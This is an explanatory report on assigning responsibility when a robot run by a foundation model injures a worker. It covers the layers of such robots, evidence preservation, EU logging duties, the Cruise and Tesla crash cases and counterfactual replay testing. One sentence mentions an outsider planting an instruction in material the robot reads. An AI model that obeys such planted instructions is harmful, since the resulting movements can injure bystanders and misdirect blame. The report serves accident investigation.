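# Attributing harm by foundation-model robots to model developer, fine-tuner, integrator and operator

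## The layers of a robot run by a foundation model, and the companies behind them

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that its developer trains on broad data so that others can adapt it to many uses. Such models run chatbots and, increasingly, robots. Older industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, while a robot run by a foundation model moves according to the model's response to camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. If such a robot injures someone, the movement that caused the injury will have depended on work by several companies, some of which may never have dealt with one another. Attributing the harm means finding out what each company's work contributed to the injury and deciding what each company is responsible for.

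At first, the problem of attributing harm will probably come up most often in warehouses. The robotics company Nomagic already runs a vision-language-action model (a model that turns camera images and words into robot movements) in live warehouses, where it halved how often the robots' own errors forced staff to step in, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*. The logistics firm GXO plans to bring in up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News, in *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Agility Robotics' earlier Digit humanoids had to work behind physical barriers, but the company designed the Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal also reported, in *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can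 Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), that humanoids on legs are still less predictable, and a bigger risk to people nearby, than similar machines on wheels.

Four layers shape what such a robot does. The base model is the general model before anyone adapts it to a particular robot or task. A fine-tune is further training of the base model on data for one robot or task, and also the resulting weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The prompt is the instructions the model receives in words, both standing ones and those for the current task. The controller is the software and electronics that turn the model's output into motor commands and enforce limits on speed, force and distance. In the simplest arrangement, a model developer trains the base model, a fine-tuner adapts it, an integrator combines the model, controller and body into a working robot and sells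 it, and an operator puts the robot to work and tells it what to do.

### From a command to a motor current

In one current design, a single vision-language-action model turns an employee's instruction, such as "put the crate on the lower shelf", into movement. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes one such model, which the company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026. The model has about five billion parameters and takes as input images from several cameras, the robot's current joint positions, and the prompt. The larger part of the network, with four billion parameters, began as Gemma3, a Google model for images and text. A smaller part of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", uses the activity of the larger part to output an action chunk, which is a short run of commands for the joints or the gripper. The robot often carries out only the beginning of the chunk before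 the model calculates a new one from fresh camera images.

*Proxy Policy Steering* (2026), a paper on adapting such models, describes how the action expert produces a chunk by refining noise. The network starts with random numbers x, drawn from a normal distribution. At each stage k, it uses x, k, the observation o and the language instruction l to compute a velocity v(x, k, o, l), which is a direction in which to push the numbers. Following these velocities from k = 1 down to k = 0 turns the noise into a clean movement. Because the starting numbers are random, the same scene and instruction can produce somewhat different movements on two runs unless someone fixes those numbers. This matters to anyone who later wants to reproduce an accident.

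The model can be written as a probability distribution p(a | o, C; θ) over movements a, given the recent observations o, the prompt C and the weights θ. The model developer trains θ and the fine-tuner then adjusts it, so after ordinary fine-tuning the same weights reflect the work of both. Whoever writes the prompt sets C. The controller does not appear in the formula because it acts on a after the model has produced it.

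The prompt for π0.7 can contain more than a one-sentence instruction. Ai and colleagues trained the model on both good and poor demonstrations, including failures, and labelled the data with the length of each episode, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a mark wherever the robot made a mistake. At run time, the prompt can ask for a short, high-quality episode. It can also include a smaller step, such as "open the fridge door", supplied by a person or a second model, and a computer-generated picture of how the scene should look a moment later, so some of the prompt may not come from a person. A company that fills in these fields can change the speed and manner of the robot's movement without changing the model's weights.

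The model's output is still only a list of numbers. In a typical robot arm, the controller compares each commanded joint position with the measured one many times a second, and raises or lowers the motor current, and with it the torque, until the gap closes. The controller also applies its limits at this stage, so if the model's output calls for a faster movement than the limit allows, the arm moves at the limit. Whether a bad command causes harm can therefore depend on how well the limit was set.

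The other design puts a language planner, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, above a set of separate skills. As Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the robot's builders declare its low-level functions to the model as tools. A tool may be a navigation routine or a whole vision-language-action model. The planner takes in live video and speech, works out the steps, and calls a tool for each. In one demonstration it fetches a snack by calling the navigation and arm functions of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. For the crate, it might call a navigation routine to reach the shelf and then send an action model the words "lift the blue crate". Google DeepMind (2025) described the same hand-over in the previous generation, where the planner gave the action model a plain-language instruction for each step. The operator's wording, the integrator's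 standing instructions and the planner's weights all shape these instructions, which are readable and so can help an investigator if somebody logged them.

The planner's output also sets when one step ends and the next begins. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 identifies when a key event occurs in a video with 91.3% accuracy and a mean error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 0.48 metres in that time, so a planner's timing is a poor substitute for a limit in the controller.

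A robot's stopping near people can come from almost any layer. Hansen and Xu found that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear, so in that robot the planner makes it stop. According to Claims Journal, the Digit 5 combines new sensors and AI algorithms with a software safety control. A developer could also train the behaviour into the base model, or an integrator could write it into the standing prompt. Engineers will like this freedom, but it complicates attribution because each company can assume that one of the others has built in the behaviour.

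### Why a layer is not the same as a company

The number of companies behind the four layers varies. Amazon builds the Proteus warehouse robot and runs it in its own warehouses, so it is both maker and operator. The current Proteus moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kg and stays in the dock areas. An upgraded version, due in Europe in the first half of 2027, can work across the warehouse floor and takes conversational prompts from staff, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). GXO, by contrast, gets its humanoids from Apptronik as a service, so an injury in one of its warehouses would involve at least two companies.

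One developer may also supply several layers. Google DeepMind offers a planner, an action model and a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself. The smaller one adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, according to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, so almost anyone in the chain could be the fine-tuner, including the developer, the robot maker, a contractor or even the customer. A single layer may involve two companies. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 starting from Google's Gemma3, so a flaw in how the model handles images could in principle come from Gemma3.

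Prompts are the layer most likely to be written by more than one party. An integrator might write standing instructions for the robot to keep out of marked zones. A shift manager at the operator then adds the afternoon's task, and the model receives both texts together. The two may conflict without either writer knowing.

In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) sorts AI supply chains by how the parts come together. A firm may build the system in-house, rely on another firm's application programming interface (API, a channel for sending requests to software that runs elsewhere), or have a system built or fine-tuned for it. Brown warns that the company that deals with the customer may lack the power, access or capability to address every risk. This is a problem for any scheme that puts all responsibility on the last company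 in the chain, though it is a weaker excuse for a company that chose its supplier and could have tested the result.

### Downloadable and hosted models

How much a company can do about a base model depends on the form in which it gets the model. Physical Intelligence has used both main forms, downloadable weights and a cloud API. It put the weights of π0, its first general model, online with fine-tuning code, and expected most users to train the model further on small or medium amounts of data from their own robots. Its latest models come through the Pi API, which opened in beta in October 2026 and lets customers upload data, fine-tune a model, and run it from the cloud on their own robots. Physical Intelligence (2026) compares this to app makers sending requests to an existing language model instead of training one. Open releases continue alongside such services. Docca (2026) reported in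 *Practice Makes Precise* that NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 and other open robotics technologies in November 2026.

Whoever downloads a model holds the exact weights that will control the robot, and can examine them, retrain them and keep them indefinitely. The developer cannot correct a customer's copy. The weights of a hosted model stay with the developer, who can replace them overnight. The robot may then move differently although neither the integrator nor the operator has changed anything. A contract can fix the version for a time, but new versions appear quickly. Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026, and Parada (2026) announced its successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November.

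Customers of a hosted model may also see very little of it. *Proxy Policy Steering* covers the case where a company can query the base model but cannot access its weights, and wants to improve its behaviour on one task using a small set of demonstrations. The method therefore has to leave the base weights unchanged. This lack of access matters more to investigators. Du and Chen (2026) present *Audita*, a system for auditing accidents among machines that act on one another's commands. They explain that an investigator can re-run the events bit for bit if the weights and the rest of the set-up are fixed, but that repeated runs of a hosted model give only a statistical estimate.

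Some models fall in between. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 runs on the robot without a network connection, but only early-access partners can get it. Brown advises policymakers to consider how a developer releases a model when they allocate responsibility for harms. This advice seems right for robots, because different companies can correct a dangerous model after the sale, depending on how it was released.

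### The running case

In this hypothetical example, a robot clearing an aisle in a warehouse in the European Union strikes a worker's arm, causing a loss of EUR 200,000. Four companies each contributed to the robot's behaviour.

| Layer | Company | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Model developer | Never trained the model to stop near people |
| Fine-tune | Fine-tuner | Trained the model on fast demonstrations with nobody in the aisle |
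| Prompt | Operator | Told the robot to clear the aisle without pausing |
| Controller | Integrator | Raised the speed allowed near people |

The fine-tuner worked for the integrator and finished before the sale. The integrator then sold the robot to the operator under its own name, with the fine-tune already included.

All four entries look bad, but each company can defend itself. The developer supplied a general model and left safety around people to those who knew the robot. The fine-tuner can point out that filming fast movements with people in the aisle would have endangered them. The operator can argue that "without pausing" was an ordinary instruction to keep working, which no safe robot should treat as permission to hit someone. The integrator can argue that a speed limit is only one protection and that the model should have stopped the arm anyway. Du and Chen expect similar disputes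 after real accidents, since the machine vendor, the algorithm provider and the factory operator all have reason to blame one another.

### Cause, carelessness, liability and final cost

"Who is responsible?" can mean four different things here, and an engineer, a judge and an insurer will not all hear the same one.

What caused the movement is a question of fact about the machine, and the answer has to come from recordings and tests. These need to establish whether the robot would still have struck the worker, and as hard, if the demonstrations had included people.

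Whether a company was careless depends on what a competent company in its place would have done. Whether it caused the harm is a separate question. If the integrator carelessly raised the speed limit, but the robot was moving more slowly than even the old limit allowed when it hit the worker, raising the limit made no difference to the injury. If the developer had plainly warned every buyer that the model does not stop for people, the model's training might still be a cause of the injury, though it would be hard to call the developer careless. Du and Chen's system separates these questions by reporting each party's duties, whether the party breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. Du and Chen offer the result as an input to legal judgment, not a replacement for it.

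Liability is the legal duty to compensate the injured person. It can arise from carelessness, but under strict liability the worker does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The integrator might owe the full EUR 200,000 for a flaw in another company's model.

Who finally pays is also a separate question. A company that has compensated the worker may have recourse, which is a claim against others who share responsibility. A contract may already have shifted the cost, or an insurer may bear it. A fine-tuner whose carelessness caused the injury could still pay nothing if the integrator has compensated the worker and the fine-tuner has no money left.

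## Securing the evidence after an accident

Investigators need records to answer any of these questions, and putting the robot back to work can destroy some of them. If the operator in the running case restarts the robot for the next shift, new camera frames may replace the old ones and an automatic update may replace the software. After a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash, the lawyer Mike Nelson advised owners to have their insurer put a crashed car on hold until someone has worked out what happened, because the insurer will otherwise probably write it off (Insurance Journal, *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case*, 2025). A robot's operator should likewise take it out of service, and should also disconnect it from the network. Before anyone switches it off, a technician should try to copy any controller memory that is erased without power, since some data may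 exist only there.

### What to preserve, and how soon it disappears

| Record | Who usually holds it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model weights | Whoever downloaded them, or the developer of a hosted model | The developer retires or replaces the hosted version |
| Fine-tuned weights and their training data | Fine-tuner and integrator | A newer fine-tune replaces them, or the fine-tuner clears its files after the project |
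| Full prompt | Integrator (standing instructions) and operator (task) | Somebody edits the text or enters the next task |
| Camera frames and other sensor data | The robot's own storage | The robot records over them, perhaps within hours |
| Model outputs and starting random numbers | The robot's computer, or the developer of a hosted model | Often nobody saves them at all |
| Controller states: speed, torque, limits in force | The controller | A short memory buffer refills, or the power goes off |
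| Safety stops | The safety controller | Somebody resets the fault and the buffer refills |
| Software updates | Integrator and operator | A later update clears the history |
| Clock offsets | Nobody, until someone measures them | The clocks correct themselves at the next restart |

A version name is weak evidence of which weights were running, because a company can change the weights without changing the name. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, is much better evidence because in practice any change to the weights produces a different code.

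Investigators can easily overlook offsets between device clocks. Suppose the controller's clock runs 0.2 seconds behind the camera's. If the controller ordered a stop 0.1 seconds after the arm touched the worker, its log will place the stop 0.1 seconds before the camera's timestamp for the contact, so a late stop will look timely. Investigators can prevent this by comparing every clock with a reference before the restart. If they arrive too late to do so, the collision may help them align the records, since it should appear both in the images and as a jolt in the motor torque.

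### Exact and statistical replay

Investigators may want to rerun the model on the inputs it received, which is why so much is saved. A model such as π0.7 starts from random numbers and everything after that is calculation, so an exact replay needs those numbers along with the weights, the prompt, the camera images and the joint positions. It also needs the same numerical software and type of processor, because these can change the order in which numbers are added, which slightly changes how the sums are rounded. Timing matters too, because it determines which images went into each action chunk.

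An exact replay also tests the evidence. If the output matches the recorded output number for number, the file is very probably complete and nobody has swapped the weights. Leaving the starting numbers out of the log is hard to excuse, because they take up very little space. A chunk of 50 steps for 20 joints needs 1,000 of them, or about 4 kilobytes, far less than a camera image.

Without the starting numbers, or without access to the weights, investigators can only rerun the situation many times and count how often the arm strikes the worker. If it does so in k of N runs, the estimated chance of a strike is p = k/N, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With 60 strikes in 200 runs, p is 30% and the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 36%. No strikes in 200 runs would still leave a chance of up to about 1.5%, so a company could not use that result to prove that its model was harmless. The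 count measures how often the system behaves this way, but a court would want to know more about the particular accident.

Du and Chen's point that a hosted model allows only a statistical estimate applies to outsiders. A developer that has kept the model version, the random seeds and the rest of the set-up could still replay the accident exactly on its own machines, and would then know more than the other parties to the dispute. If the developer has since replaced the model, an outsider's 200 runs test the replacement rather than the model involved in the accident.

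When the developer hosts the model, the evidence is also split between companies. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, study software agents that call hosted models. They describe a model vendor that sees only what crosses its API, and an operator that controls the agent's prompts, tools and surrounding software. They assume that the vendor logs each call's input, output, time and account, but only for a limited period. For a robot, such a log would hold the images and instructions the model received and the movements it returned, but not what the controller did with those movements. It would be a useful second copy, because a company that altered the prompt in its own files could not alter the developer's copy.

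### What the law requires companies to record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets two recording requirements for machines in Annex III, section 1.2.1. The first is a "tracing log" of interventions and of safety-software versions uploaded after the machine goes on the market or into service. The log must remain enabled for five years after each upload. The second applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must allow data on how software-based safety systems reach safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for one year after collection.

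The one-year duty probably excludes much of what a foundation model does. A software speed limiter has a safety function, so the duty would cover its decisions. It probably would not cover the base model's ordinary choices of where to move the arm, unless the integrator relies on the model itself to stop near people. It is also debatable whether a model whose weights stay fixed after the sale is "self-evolving".

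Both provisions reserve the data "exclusively" for showing a national authority that the machine conforms, after the authority makes a reasoned request. Neither gives the injured worker a right to see the log, so the worker may have to ask a court to order disclosure.

The Regulation originally had a start date of 14 January 2027. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* moved the repeal of the Machinery Directive to 20 January 2027, and a table in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* shows the same correction to the Regulation's start date. Robots lawfully on the market under the Directive before 20 January may stay there, so many machines in use will have neither log.

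The EU AI Act divides responsibility for keeping logs between the provider and the operator. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk systems, the class with the heaviest duties, to be built so that they can log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider, broadly the company that markets the system under its own name, to retain the logs it controls. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the same duty for the operator, which the Act calls the deployer.

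| Duty | Falls on | Covers | Minimum retention | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, tracing log | Manufacturer, through the design | Interventions and safety-software versions | Five years after upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, decision data | Manufacturer, through the design | Decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
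| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider, through the design | Ability to log relevant events | None stated | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Logs under its control | Six months | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Operator | Logs under its control | Six months | Same dates |

The later date is for AI in regulated products. Machinery follows a separate route because the European Union's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 removed it from the AI Act's direct application. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Articles 12 and 19, but the Omnibus does not list Article 26. The robot's operator may therefore have no specific duty under these rules to keep the logs.

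The six-month duty to keep logs is also short, since it could end by the time an injured worker has recovered enough to ask for them.

Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute notes, the choice of data depends on the risk assessment and the system's purpose. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors misses failures in how people delegate to a system and oversee it. In the running case, such a log might contain the order to clear the aisle but not show whether anyone was supervising the robot. That information would be useful, but an investigator cannot count on receiving even all the inputs and outputs.

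### Recorders for robots

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, equivalent to an aircraft's flight recorder, that would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal state. European standards work has so far been narrower. *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, specifies a tracing log to support the Machinery Regulation. The machine would have to log changes to safety settings and safety software automatically, with a time stamp or counter so that investigators can put events in order. It would also have to protect the log against tampering, record any deletion of it, and store each entry for at least five years.

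The log records changes, so it would leave out much of an accident. The draft expressly excludes events that put the machine into a safe state, such as a person breaking the beam of a safety light curtain. It does not require the log to keep the software versions themselves, and it allows a checksum (a short code similar to a hash) to identify a changed setting. The log could then prove that somebody changed the speed limit without showing the old or new value. Logging also need only start when the machine goes into service, so if the integrator raised the limit before the sale, the log might not show it.

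A recorder used to attribute harm would need to keep about the last minute of frames, prompts, outputs, random seeds and controller states, and lock them when the robot hits something or a person presses the emergency stop. It should also send a copy to a place no single company controls. Du and Chen's Audita partly does this with signed records.

### Accidents that turned on missing data

In October 2023 a human driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise in San Francisco. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car then pulled towards the kerb and dragged her more than 20 feet. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to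 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Employees had tried to show NHTSA the video in a call that morning, but the part showing the dragging did not play. They handed over a copy the same day, but Cruise did not correct the omission, even in a further report ten days after the accident.

The omitted movement was the one that most clearly came from Cruise's own software. Without it, the human driver's collision looks like the source of nearly all the harm. SFist (2024) reported that NHTSA discovered the omission when it watched the video it had requested, and that it imposed a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise separately agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

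The Florida verdict against Tesla concerned a 2019 crash in which a Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car immediately uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla and then marked its copy for deletion. Tesla told the victims' side that it did not have the data. In 2024 a hacker working for the victims' side found the snapshot within minutes in a forensic copy of the car's computer, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. He had opposed Tesla's suggestion to switch the computer on, which could have started an update and destroyed the evidence.

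A Tesla engineer testified that somebody had probably deleted the server copy, but Tesla later said in court that it had held the data all along. Tesla had also told the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) that it can search for a snapshot by the ID of the car's Autopilot computer or of the trip. Anyone asking a robot company to preserve data should therefore quote the serial numbers and the exact time, which makes a failed search less likely.

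Both sides then used the snapshot, which showed the car detecting a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned the driver. The jury put 33% of the liability on Tesla, which faced damages of $243 million. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict, though nobody can know what the jury would have decided without it. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay for recovering them. The verdict was still under appeal in July 2026, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

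Good records can also help the manufacturer. The family of a 76-year-old woman sued both Tesla and the driver who hit her home (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator fully, which overrode Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

### How a gap appears, and whom it favours

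Gaps in a robot's records may be easy to overlook. Frame numbers may jump, or the log may begin at the first restart after the accident. A company may give the model's version as "latest", or say a file is corrupted, as a Tesla technician did in the Florida case. A summary may also read smoothly but omit an event, as Cruise's report did, and the only reliable check is to compare it with the raw recording.

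A missing record usually helps the company whose layer it describes and hurts the injured person, who normally has to prove the case. But an operator that gave a harmless instruction needs the prompt log to show it, and a developer may need the recorded output to prove that its model commanded a slower movement than the arm made. Such companies have good reason to save their own copies early. Records are also often lost innocently, so a missing file alone is weak evidence of concealment.

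### The evidence list for the running case

The worker's representatives, or an investigator, should ask for these items roughly in this order, starting with what will disappear first.

1. The controller's memory, with the arm's speed and torque, the speed limit in force, any safety stops, and the reading of every clock. A gap favours the integrator, because nobody could then show that the higher limit made the arm faster.
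2. Camera frames and other sensor data from before, during and after the strike. Losing them helps all four companies, which could argue that the worker stepped into the arm's path too late for any robot to stop.
3. The model's outputs and starting random numbers, from the robot or, if the model was hosted, from the developer. Without them the developer and the fine-tuner can more easily blame the controller.
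4. The complete prompt as the model received it, including the integrator's standing instructions and the operator's order to clear the aisle without pausing, with times. If only the standing instructions survive, the operator gains.
5. The installed weights with their hash, from the integrator, and the original base weights, from the developer. If only the combined weights survive, the developer and the fine-tuner can each blame the other.
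6. The history of software updates and of the speed setting, with old and new values, dates and names, reaching back before the sale. A history that starts at delivery favours the integrator.
7. The fast demonstrations, the fine-tuner's training settings and its instructions from the integrator. If these are missing, the fine-tuner can say that it trained what the integrator ordered, and the integrator can deny it.
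8. The developer's test results and any warning to buyers that the model had no training in stopping near people. A missing warning hurts the developer if it really gave one, so this is one document it will probably have kept.

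## Finding which layer produced the harmful movement

Once investigators have this evidence, they can run a counterfactual replay. They put the robot back into the recorded situation, replace one or more layers with reference versions that represent how those layers should have been, and see whether the arm still hits the worker. They first rebuild the scene and check that the unaltered robot repeats the accident in it. Then they replace the layers one at a time, and then in pairs. Testing pairs takes the most runs, but skipping them in the running example would wrongly clear both the fine-tune and the prompt.

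### Choosing where the replay starts

A replay has to start before the error, and the recording often shows roughly when the error occurred. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated household robot 100 times and examined the 81 failures. For each failure, they looked for the earliest error that stopped the task and that the robot did not correct within three further planning attempts. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the labels and people checked them. Planning accounted for 21.0% of the failures, navigation for 25.9% and manipulation with the arm for 53.1%. Three reviewers all agreed on 26 of 30 sampled cases, but they could see the simulator's exact object positions, which no warehouse will be able to supply.

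The layer where an error shows up may not be the only one that could have prevented it. Wang and colleagues raised the success rate from 19% to 47% without changing the action model, by adding planning guidance, a visual memory and small corrections to the position of the base and gripper.

Log messages that report success are weak evidence too. *DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that finds a person, greets them and presents a vehicle. Ten of 20 simulated runs failed, and in six of those the components on both sides of a handover had reported success. At one handover, the navigation routine stopped once the robot was in the right place, but the greeting only worked if the robot also faced the person. On a real robot, the automatic diagnosis agreed with human observers on two of three failed or partly failed runs, but three runs are too few to show much about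 its accuracy.

The model's internal activity can narrow down the moment further. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small network on the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to predict whether a failure was coming and which of ten types it would be. They used 228 simulated tasks and 8 real ones, and released 3,180 annotated episodes. Training on the activity before each failure, rather than after it, improved early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, found that reading π0.5's internal activity detected failures about as well as, or better than, having a separate vision-language model watch the robot.

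These methods need access to the model's internals, so with a hosted model only the developer could use them. They also predict whether the robot will fail at its task, so they could miss a case where it clears an aisle successfully but hits someone on the way.

### Rebuilding the scene

Investigators could restage the accident with the real robot and a padded dummy. This is the most faithful method, but hundreds of runs for every setting would take weeks, so they will have to simulate most replays and check them with a few physical runs. *PolaRiS* (2025) describes how to build a simulated scene from scans of a room and its objects. Investigators could do this after an accident if nobody has cleared the scene.

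If the original scene has been disturbed, investigators may have to reconstruct it from a camera frame. *SceneRig* (Luo, Liu et al., 2026) rebuilt tabletop scenes from a single image with depth measurements, then ran the same models in the simulation and on the real robot. The outcomes matched in 69% of 100 episodes, compared with 54% for an earlier method. In one scene, the earlier method had merged an apple and a plate into a single object, so lifting the apple also lifted the plate. A 69% match is modest when there are only two possible outcomes, but even a perfect copy would not reach 100%, because the real robot's behavior varies between runs.

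Simulation reproduces comparisons more reliably than absolute rates. In *DREAM* (2026), the rebuilt scenes ranked three models in the same order as the real robot on both tasks, but success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation in all but one case. Investigators should therefore put more weight on how much changing a layer shifts the contact rate than on the rate itself.

### Checking that the replay repeats the accident

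The simplest check is to send the recorded motor commands to the simulated robot, without running the model, and see whether the robot follows the recorded path. Such a replay can fail even under ideal conditions. *DexArena* (2026) reports that only 78% of 4,112 successful recordings succeeded again when replayed from the same starting state in the simulator that had produced them. The movements began to drift shortly after the start, and tasks with more contact did worse. *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment of Chunk-Based VLA Manipulation* (2026) reports that a real arm deviated from the simulated path by less than 1 cm on average over 200 replays of pushing a cube, and deviated most during contact.

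Simulators are most accurate when an arm swings through free air, so in the running case a replay can show more reliably whether the arm reached the worker than how hard it hit. A robot that had been shoving crates beforehand would be harder to replay.

Simulated contact can be badly wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that correctly places a can in a basket, after which the can shoots out at 22 metres per second with nothing touching it but the basket. The physics engine, PhysX, had calculated that a can and a basket wall overlapped by about 2 cm when they were not touching, and had pushed them apart in a single step. One model failed this task 23 times, and 18 of those failures became successes when Zhou and colleagues replayed the same actions with a limit on how fast PhysX pushes objects apart. Anyone who looked only at the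 outcomes would have blamed the model. Zhou and colleagues also found that PhysX cannot accurately restore a saved state after objects have touched, so they replayed each episode from the beginning.

If the force of the blow matters, measuring it physically is safer than simulating it. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) matched simulated contact to measurements on a manikin's forearm and abdomen but reused the forearm values for the upper arm, so a worker struck there could reasonably dispute the simulated force.

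Small errors in the starting position can also change the result of a replay. To handle them, *R2S-Eval* (2026) shifts objects by up to 1 cm and retries up to eight times, until a replay succeeds. This is reasonable for reproducing known successes, but in an accident investigation it would mean retrying until a collision occurred. Investigators should instead vary the starting positions within the measurement error and count every run.

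After checking the scene, investigators let the model control the simulated robot again. If the accident set-up never produces contact, something is missing from the reconstruction or the accident was a rare event, and replacing layers will not show which one produced the harmful movement. Another difficulty is that a simulated worker who follows the recorded path will not step back from a slower arm, as a real worker might.

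### What each replacement can show

After replacing a layer, investigators must rerun the rest of the system, because a different movement changes the camera images and therefore the commands that follow. Two runs may then differ by chance. To account for this, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for software agents, repeats the altered step and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Here, 200 runs per setting serve the same purpose.

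To test whether the prompt caused the movement, investigators might replace the operator's order with "clear the aisle", leaving out "without pausing". If contacts fall, the wording mattered, but if they don't, the model may simply be ignoring its instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks after the instruction was deleted. When the instruction asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the tested models tended to go for the original object. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that real robots did much the same.

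A useful control is to tell the robot to stay still. If the arm moves anyway, an unchanged contact count is weak evidence about the operator's wording and stronger evidence about the model. If a planner sits above the action model, investigators need to rerun the planner too, because in the system described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a reworded instruction never reaches the part that moves the arm. If an outsider planted an instruction in something the robot read, the test may point to the prompt even though the operator didn't write that instruction.

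**Perception.** Camera images are an input to the model and not one of the four layers, but someone chose where to mount the camera and how to light the aisle. Investigators can render the same scene from the intended camera position, or in better light, and count again. How much this matters varies enormously between models. Li and colleagues reran the benchmark that Fei and colleagues had built, which has 10,030 altered tasks, and obtained these success rates:

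| Model | Unaltered tasks | Reworded instruction | Moved camera | Changed object layout | Changed starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.2% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 42.2% | 3.7% |
| π0 | 92.4% | 64.9% | 17.0% | 73.3% | 7.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.9% | 85.2% | 55.9% | 74.0% | 24.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 85.6% | 71.9% | 86.7% | 74.0% |

A knocked camera could therefore make π0 fail but have little effect on its successor. Published figures like these can't replace testing the model that was in the robot, and some may be wrong. For π0 with noisy images, Fei and colleagues reported a success rate of 79.0%, while Li and colleagues got 18.7%, close to what other independent tests found.

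If a robot has several cameras, each needs to be tested separately. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the images, success rates collapsed, but when they left the wrist camera on, three models still had success rates between 43% and 67%.

**Fine-tune.** The reference version here is the same base model, fine-tuned in the same way but on demonstrations that include people in the aisle. If contacts fall, the choice of demonstrations made a difference, but further tests are needed to tell whether the base model was also at fault. Training is partly random, so investigators should make several reference fine-tunes in case one is unusually cautious.

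**Controller.** This replacement is the easiest, because investigators only have to restore the old speed limit. But simulated robots follow commands more accurately than real ones, so a stop that just misses the worker in simulation might not miss in the warehouse. Li and colleagues ran 25 movements on a real humanoid and in simulation, using two versions of one controller. For the two versions, errors in body position were 11% and 19% larger on the real robot, and the sharpest jolts were 17% and 36% stronger. Investigators can also easily test a controller on the real robot, with nobody nearby.

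### Replacing layers in pairs

In the running case, investigators make 200 replays in each setting.

| Setting | Runs with contact | Contact rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident set-up | 60 | 30% | 24% to 37% |
| Reference fine-tune only | about 60 | about 30% | 24% to 37% |
| Reference prompt only | about 60 | about 30% | 24% to 37% |
| Reference fine-tune and reference prompt | 6 | 3% | 1% to 6% |
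| Old speed limit restored, nothing else changed | 6 | 3% | 1% to 6% |

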